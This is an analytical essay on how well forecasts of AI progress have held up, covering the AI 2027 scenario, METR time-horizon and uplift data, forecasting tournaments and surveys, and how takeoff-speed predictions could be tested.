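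AI 2027 scored worst on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research. The scenario assumed that this speedup was already noticeable when it was written. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year came out about the same as its original estimate for the start. It later said that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The scenario overestimated the level of uplift, but uplift may still have grown about as fast during 2025 as predicted.

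The score for time horizons depends on which curve they are compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph. titotal had noticed that this curve didn't come from the model, and Lifland confirmed this by plotting actual model runs beside it.

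The right figure for judging the model is 1.04, but 0.66 is fairer for judging what the public was told, because hardly anyone had looked at the model's runs. The 1.04 is also less impressive than it looks. The model's actual runs start lower than the published curve but arrive at about the same date, so they have to climb more steeply later, and by early 2026 METR's data had tested only the earlier, gentler part.

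The qualitative predictions held up better. Agents stumbled and coding agents took off, as predicted. The main error was about competition: the top American companies were within about two months of each other, not the predicted three to nine. Another check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, concluded in autumn 2025 that everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September, and described the scenario as about a month ahead of events. A month's delay on a five-month forecast is a pace of 83%, and at that pace the delay grows for later dates.

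### What those who called it refuted got right

By the end of 2025, many people thought events had refuted *AI 2027*. They were right that progress was slower than in the story, by about a third according to the authors' figures. They were also right that the published graph was too steep, that the model contained errors, and that the authors now expected full automation of coding years later than before.

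But none of the scenario's 2027 dates had passed, and at 65% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would still arrive in December 2027. The slower progress was also unsurprising, because Alexander had described the scenario in Astral Codex Ten as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on the last day of that year, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. The group said that this change came more from better modelling than from new evidence about AI. In particular, it now assumed that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding. The revision is a reason to distrust the old model, and outsiders could reasonably count it against the scenario. But the sceptics were wrong to treat it as evidence that AI had hit an obstacle in 2025.

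In early 2026, one could reasonably have concluded that a takeoff in 2027 had become less likely and that 2028 to 2030 fitted the data better. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

### Later, then sooner

The authors have changed both their dates and the milestone they attach them to:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
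|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland), intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Only the three middle rows are directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments, as well as at coding, so it should arrive after Automated Coder. The move from January 2030 to 2027 in Lifland's column therefore understates how much he changed his mind. Kokotajlo's forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher can be compared directly. In August he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he thought it would probably arrive in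 2027.

The December forecast moved closer to the 2032 date given by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines. Three months later the authors moved their dates earlier again, partly because time horizons were growing faster and partly because Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for Automated Coder. According to AI Futures Project, he cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because a new Claude model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that cut removes about six months from the forecast. It rests on his judgement of one model, which is harder to check than a growth rate.

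In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase reflects new data. But the August version also dropped several predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. So the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that much.

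In the same update, the group called the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter did worse. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing getting chips, and the group thought it would probably have heard if that had happened. The scenario did better on how far behind China would be, with a forecast of about six months against the group's estimate of seven. Its biggest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI, which had not changed in the chosen survey.

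In August, the group also introduced a new way to forecast Automated Coder. It takes the uplift in coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the remainder's doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

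The projected date for Automated Coder depends heavily on how much AI helps now. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speedup, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys. With those numbers, Automated Coder arrives around the end of May 2027. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, and a doubling time of 5 months, it arrives in spring 2030.

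This method gave similar dates to others based on time horizons and on revenue, which made the group "somewhat more confident". The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they could have steered towards their existing views without noticing. The ranges in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were still very wide. Lifland's middle 80% for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

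### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, perhaps 80% of it because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the scenario, and even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance.

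The factor of 1.7 applies to all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, whereas the 1.9 that the scenario reaches at the end of 2026 applies only to software research. The original timelines model averaged the speedups for software and computing power, with the speedup for computing power fixed at 1. On that basis, a factor of 1.9 for software gives (1.9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.45 overall, which is lower than 1.7. An overall factor of 1.7 needs a factor of 2.4 for software.

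The group then used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
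| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The five estimates fall within a narrow range, but they aren't independent, since most of the methods rely on evidence about Anthropic. The earliest date is also sensitive to assumptions. It moved later when the group added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May.

Lifland and colleagues considered both bad parameter values and bad structure as reasons the model had been so wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is just short of full automation. The runs that do match the 1.7 suggest another. In the median one, AI already chose and interpreted experiments as well as a median researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results mentioned in August by Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, had hinted at this. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human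 experts at such judgements, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

In December 2025 the group moved its dates back, largely because it expected less of a speedup before full automation of coding. If METR is right, that was the wrong direction, and the original model, despite its bugs, may turn out to have given a better date than the more careful model that replaced it. That wouldn't vindicate the original model, since the date could be right by luck, and titotal's objections would still stand.

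The other possibility is that the model was roughly right and the estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3, and near the bottom of that range the model's error would be much smaller. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When one uncertain report indicates that something with a 4% chance under a model has happened, confidence in both the model and the report should fall somewhat, but the group seems to have lost confidence almost entirely in the model.

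Mowshowitz made nearly the opposite criticism. He thought many who changed their forecasts after the report were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If so, the size of November's revision reflects how slowly forecasters had updated before more than how much they learned that month.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

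*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against the scenario. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles the work their own staff give it. The tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google.

Naam also estimated that the best models would score 26.7 hours on METR's tests at the start of September. His central estimates of real-world horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the METR figure was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. The gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have under either the scenario or METR's trend.

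His explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, and most real work is messier. METR shares some of this worry. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months but were getting harder to measure.

Naam's data casts doubt on the step from METR's tests to a superhuman coder. It doesn't refute the scenario's time-horizon forecast, which was about the tests themselves. The forecasters had partly allowed for the difference between the tests and real work. In the original model, Lifland required a time horizon of ten years because the tests are tidier, while another forecaster required only six weeks. A gap of 111 times undermines the six-week requirement much more than the ten-year one. It also makes Kokotajlo's decision to cut his requirement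 from three years to one look riskier.

How much delay the gap implies depends on how fast horizons in real work grow. If they also doubled every 3.6 months, they would close the 111-fold gap to today's benchmark levels in 6.8 doublings, or about two years. If they grow much more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI, the delay could be far longer. His argument depends more on this slow growth than on the ratio, but the finding is based on only four months of data from one company.

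The comparison has other limits, some of which Naam discusses. Staff sometimes give AI impossible tasks, and these count as failures. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for Anthropic, but the comparison includes little or no data from that company, which hasn't published figures of the same quality. Naam's figures and METR's could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI that is reliable only on 12-minute tasks still saves a lot of time when staff give it hundreds a day.

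METR's tests suggest that the scenario's time-horizon prediction for the end of 2026 will fail, at least for public models. The scenario predicts a horizon of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at an 80% success rate, while the best public models in November managed 27 hours at only 50%. The prediction is also less definite than it looks, because the group's newer forecasting model gives a horizon of about a year at the end of 2026 if AI advances as fast as in the scenario.

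AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027. If that month passes without one, we will learn very little, because the authors have been saying since February 2026 that progress is behind the scenario's schedule. The end of 2027 will be a better test. If no company has an Automated Coder by then, progress since April 2025 will have been below 64% of the scenario's pace, lower than the authors' main estimate has ever been, and their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will also have failed.

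## Who has forecast recent AI progress best?

*AI 2027* came from a handful of people, so its record can't show whether AI experts forecast better than professional forecasters, or whether either group does better than simply extending past trends. Tournaments and surveys are more useful for these comparisons because many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. No group has been the most accurate on everything. People who follow AI closely have mostly been more accurate about what AI systems would be able to do, while forecasts that the wider economy would hardly change have been right so far.

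### The 2022 tournament

The question about Nick Bostrom and AGI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to know whether participants with opposing views could change each other's minds.

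By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The AI results surprised both groups, as *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
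| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the outcomes were independent, the experts had given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000, a 65-fold difference. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If that alone decided the outcomes, each group's chance for all four would be its lowest single forecast, the one for the olympiad, and the experts' advantage would shrink to a factor of 3.7. The real advantage is probably between these two figures.

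The experts' better forecasts on AI may not reflect any special insight, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. We would see the same pattern if specialists simply tend to be optimistic about their own field.

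Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not, however, beat two rules that require no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The AI benchmark questions were of neither kind, so the result is a poor reason to ignore forecasters on AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

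### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The year-ahead forecasts in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) were much more accurate, with Ajeya Cotra's ranking third. The survey collected answers from an unusual group of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

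| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
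| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. Here, unlike in the tournament, the group clearly beat the simplest rule.

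The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was far too low among people who answered before the announcement and too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two.

Respondents' worst benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, where they underestimated progress. Some thought the tasks were hard and didn't look at the trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, where the benchmark would saturate, but progress stopped short of that.

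Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new weapons, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but OpenAI could also raise the weapons rating if a model gave enough help to people with basic training.

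Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, because its number for OpenAI was from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only about $19.2 billion.

Respondents could add ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They were fairly well calibrated on the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, unlike the readers who answered Carlini's questions, but only 58% of their ranges for revenue did. The organisers have since run a similar survey for 2026 with added questions about uplift, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

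### The LEAP panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The launch report by Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts and found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

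Many of the panel's first forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Todd, who joined in August 2025, predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most panellists' forecasts. The median respondent to AI Digest had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, with at least six months' less information. On this benchmark, a self-selected group of enthusiasts beat a panel chosen for its expertise. Some of the difference may come from the starting figures, since AI Digest used OpenAI's own score for o3, while Epoch AI's tests of the same model gave about 19%.

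Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, was also well above average. By Todd's account, AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Panellists disagreed a great deal about this benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on its hard problems by 2030. A median doesn't show these forecasts, and some of the people who made them may turn out to be the best forecasters on the panel.

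In spring 2026, the panel was still underestimating the pace of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave of questions that opened on 20 April, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, although time horizons had recently been doubling about every four.

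In the same wave, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance, so the unconditional dates are later. The overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057.

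The question was also about when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. An earlier LEAP question, about the speed of AI progress, had a similar design, and the institute at first reported the answers as if they were plain probabilities. The critic titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and is asked what share of the panel will say that it happened. They expect 70% of the panel to say so if it does happen and 20% if it doesn't. Their answer should be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25%, two and a half times the probability they actually give it. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood.

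LEAP's best feature is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, on a ten-point scale where 7 is "technology of the decade" and 8 is "technology of the century". The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts in the tournament, raised their average about twice as much, though most individuals hardly changed their answers.

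More recent waves have asked about outcomes that are further off, so nobody will be able to score most of the answers for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that would kill over 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes expected benefits if progress is rapid, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

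### AI researchers and the 2054 forecast

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results, in which the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A week later, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration about the technology industry's treatment of mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes the declaration as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open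 problem in mathematics.

The 2054 date looks absurd now, but other forecasts that sound better were nearly as far off. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. If each forecaster thought the chance was the same every year, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about 2% a year, Todd's 7% about 3% (if it dates from August 2025) and LEAP's 60% about 6%, so they all thought it very unlikely to happen in 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict something like it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

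The earlier surveys in the series show how easily a group can look better at forecasting than it is. The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker. When Asterisk scored the median dates in 2023, six had been too early and six too late, the even split we would hope for from median forecasts. But in the 2022 survey, whose respondents were nearly all new, nine milestones arrived before the median date and none after. Eight of the nine arrived before the respondents' 90% ranges began.

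ChatGPT appeared three months after the 2022 survey and met five milestones that the surveyed researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but their median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

In his Asterisk article, Scott Alexander suggests that respondents were partly choosing a wait that sounded reasonable, whatever the year. If a milestone sounds hard but not impossible, someone might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If it happens in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, although the reasoning was the same. The data fits this halfway, since the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, and a constant wait would have moved it six.

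So at least some of the 2016 survey's success was luck. Its median date for AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066, which was about 40 years too late.

Survey answers also depend on how the organisers word the question. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2138. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers may be too optimistic about their own field, as the climate experts in the tournament were. That would make their dates too early, but since 2022 AI researchers' biggest misses have been too late. They have been correcting for this, and their median for machines that can do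 every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared several of these groups with company leaders. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

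Todd's own record was mixed. Of the five formal forecasts Todd discusses from the LEAP panel, three have stayed within the range Todd gave and two were much too slow:

| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
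| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (all leading companies) | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, which Todd considers one of the most accurate forecasts, underestimated revenue for this period. It forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion is the only one of these that may prove too high.

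The finding that most people expected slower progress than occurred seems solid, but the ranking of the groups is less certain. Company leaders didn't answer the same questions as the others, and they mostly made remarks in interviews without giving odds, so nobody can score them. Their place in the ranking depends on which remarks we count and how we read them. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code in three to six months fits Todd's rule if he meant the code at Anthropic, which got there within about 18 months, but not if he meant the whole industry's.

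Some of Todd's own entries are informal too. A March 2025 article described what a "continuation of trend" would look like by the end of 2026, and Todd later judged about three of its figures to be on track and three or four too slow. Todd openly acknowledges doing the grading, and the verdict is hardly self-serving. Still, someone else might have chosen different sentences to grade.

The choice of questions also favours people who think about benchmarks. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of predictions by the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, acknowledges a similar bias. The most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so it favours numbers over strategic claims that may matter more.

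A bigger problem is that all of these outcomes come from one fast period, and correlated questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one. This was sensible when both seemed plausible, but the faster trend continued, so nearly every number was too low. Someone who had bet on the faster trend would have done well on many benchmarks, but we would have learned about as much from that as from one lucky guess.

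Another of Todd's mistakes, extrapolating benchmark scores in a straight line, had nothing to do with luck. While a score is still low, progress that takes it from 2% to 4% will next take it to about 8%, not 6%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected this and stopped averaging the two trends, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate. An improvement that follows from a known correction is better evidence of skill than a single good year.

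### Jobs, GDP and other slow-moving things

Forecasters also overestimated some changes. AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to rise to 2%, but it barely moved. The few who predicted more than 5% were often thinking of job losses that hadn't happened.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In 2025 Todd expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". LEAP's median expert was similarly cautious about hiring, expecting the share of recruits with a year's experience or less at 15 top technology companies to stay close to its current low level.

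These forecasts deserve less credit than their accuracy suggests, because someone who had never heard of ChatGPT would probably have predicted the same. They were also compatible with very fast growth in AI. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July is only about 0.1% of the world's economic output. AI revenue could grow tenfold and still be hard to spot in the GDP figures.

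But they do count against anyone who expected high benchmark scores to change the economy straight away. Someone who knew in 2024 that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years might well have expected mass unemployment by then. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the mathematics but right about the labour market had a better idea of what most people would notice.

### Short-run accuracy and transformative AI

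The tournament is the best test so far of whether these records can help us decide whom to trust about the 2030s, because the people who forecast benchmark scores for 2024 also gave their odds of disasters by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

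This means nobody can cite the tournament to show that good forecasters think AI is safe, or that they think it is dangerous. It also doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because the study could only compare short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs. We can't measure long-run accuracy until the outcomes are known. Perhaps the best short-run forecasters are better at judging the next 75 years but disagree for other reasons.

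The test was also too weak to detect a modest link. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If only 30% of the variation between participants' scores reflected skill, and skill had a true correlation of 0.2 with beliefs about risk, the measured correlation would be about 0.2 × √0.3 = 0.11. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.11 could not be distinguished from chance.

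The AI Digest survey has a similar result for timelines. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI reports average accuracy scores of −0.014 and +0.059 on the benchmark questions, a trivial gap given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

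Even when people clearly disagree on a question, learning the answer may not change their views much. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Suppose a result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, but it would only raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 1.2%. To raise it to 20%, the result would have to be about 200 times as likely.

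Skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over to economic effects either, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. The problems in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research, are separate exercises with good feedback, while a real research team works on many things at once in millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can do the team's job. Employers also have to trust the system, reorganise work around it and deal with its mistakes, and benchmarks don't measure any of that.

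Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models are getting more impressive at the pace people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks its survey mostly supports this, but revenue grew faster than even a very optimistic group predicted. Customers were evidently finding uses for AI that benchmark forecasters had not anticipated. Revenue is probably a better guide to economic effects than benchmarks are, though it measures what companies pay for AI and not how much of their work AI has taken over.

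Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody knows how quickly that ability declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if some event occurred. Predicting when transformative AI will arrive is also very different from answering ordinary questions, because the wait is longer and the event has no close precedent. So we can't assume that the winner of a one-year contest, human or AI, has much of an advantage in predicting that date.

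More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including ones on spending on computer research, the share of people in work and the software industry's share of the US economy. These are closer than a reading test to what makes AI transformative, and the wait of about eight years is closer to a typical timeline. Until then, we learn most from short-run questions when people with rival theories give clearly different odds. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did this for the olympiad gold medal while arguing about how suddenly takeoff would come.

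## How can predictions about the speed of takeoff be tested?

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden. Christiano expected companies to compete so hard that, before anyone built a world-changing AI, someone would already be selling a slightly worse one with slightly less impact. Yudkowsky thought a few final improvements could turn a system of limited use into one that outclassed humanity, much as fairly small changes to the brains of apes had produced a species that could go to the Moon.

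### Measuring takeoff by world output

Christiano proposed a test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any past boom in the world economy.

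The test avoids having to define AGI, but its result would come too late to be much use, because we would know that a takeoff had been fast only after output had doubled within a year. It also measures economic output rather than what AI can do. Yudkowsky argued that regulation could keep AI out of industries such as medicine and housing until the very end, so GDP might barely move before a sudden takeoff. Christiano's view doesn't require rapid growth yet either, so ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with both views.

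AI's abilities and the economy could also take off at different speeds. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. By then, world output would have grown only about 13% in four years. If factories and power stations then took four years to double output, and only later doubled it in one year, the takeoff would count as slow, even though AI's abilities had grown very quickly.

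### Forecasts that depend on a milestone

Most takeoff forecasts are conditional. They state how quickly one milestone will follow another, and we can't score them until the first has arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 70% chance, and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 a 50% chance, which would fit the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. The second can't happen without the first, so the implied takeoff forecast is:

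P(expert-beating AI before 2028, if a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027) = 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 71%

Suppose a sceptic gives the two milestones probabilities of 10% and 7%. The sceptic's conditional probability of the second given the first is 70%, almost the same as the first forecaster's. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the sceptic will score far better on both dates, but the outcome will provide no evidence about the takeoff forecast, on which the two nearly agree.

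Rival forecasters also tend to expect the same things in the near term. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online games shop Steam and can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would presumably manage both. If Erdil's predictions for 2027 come true, they will hardly help us choose between the two forecasters' timelines.

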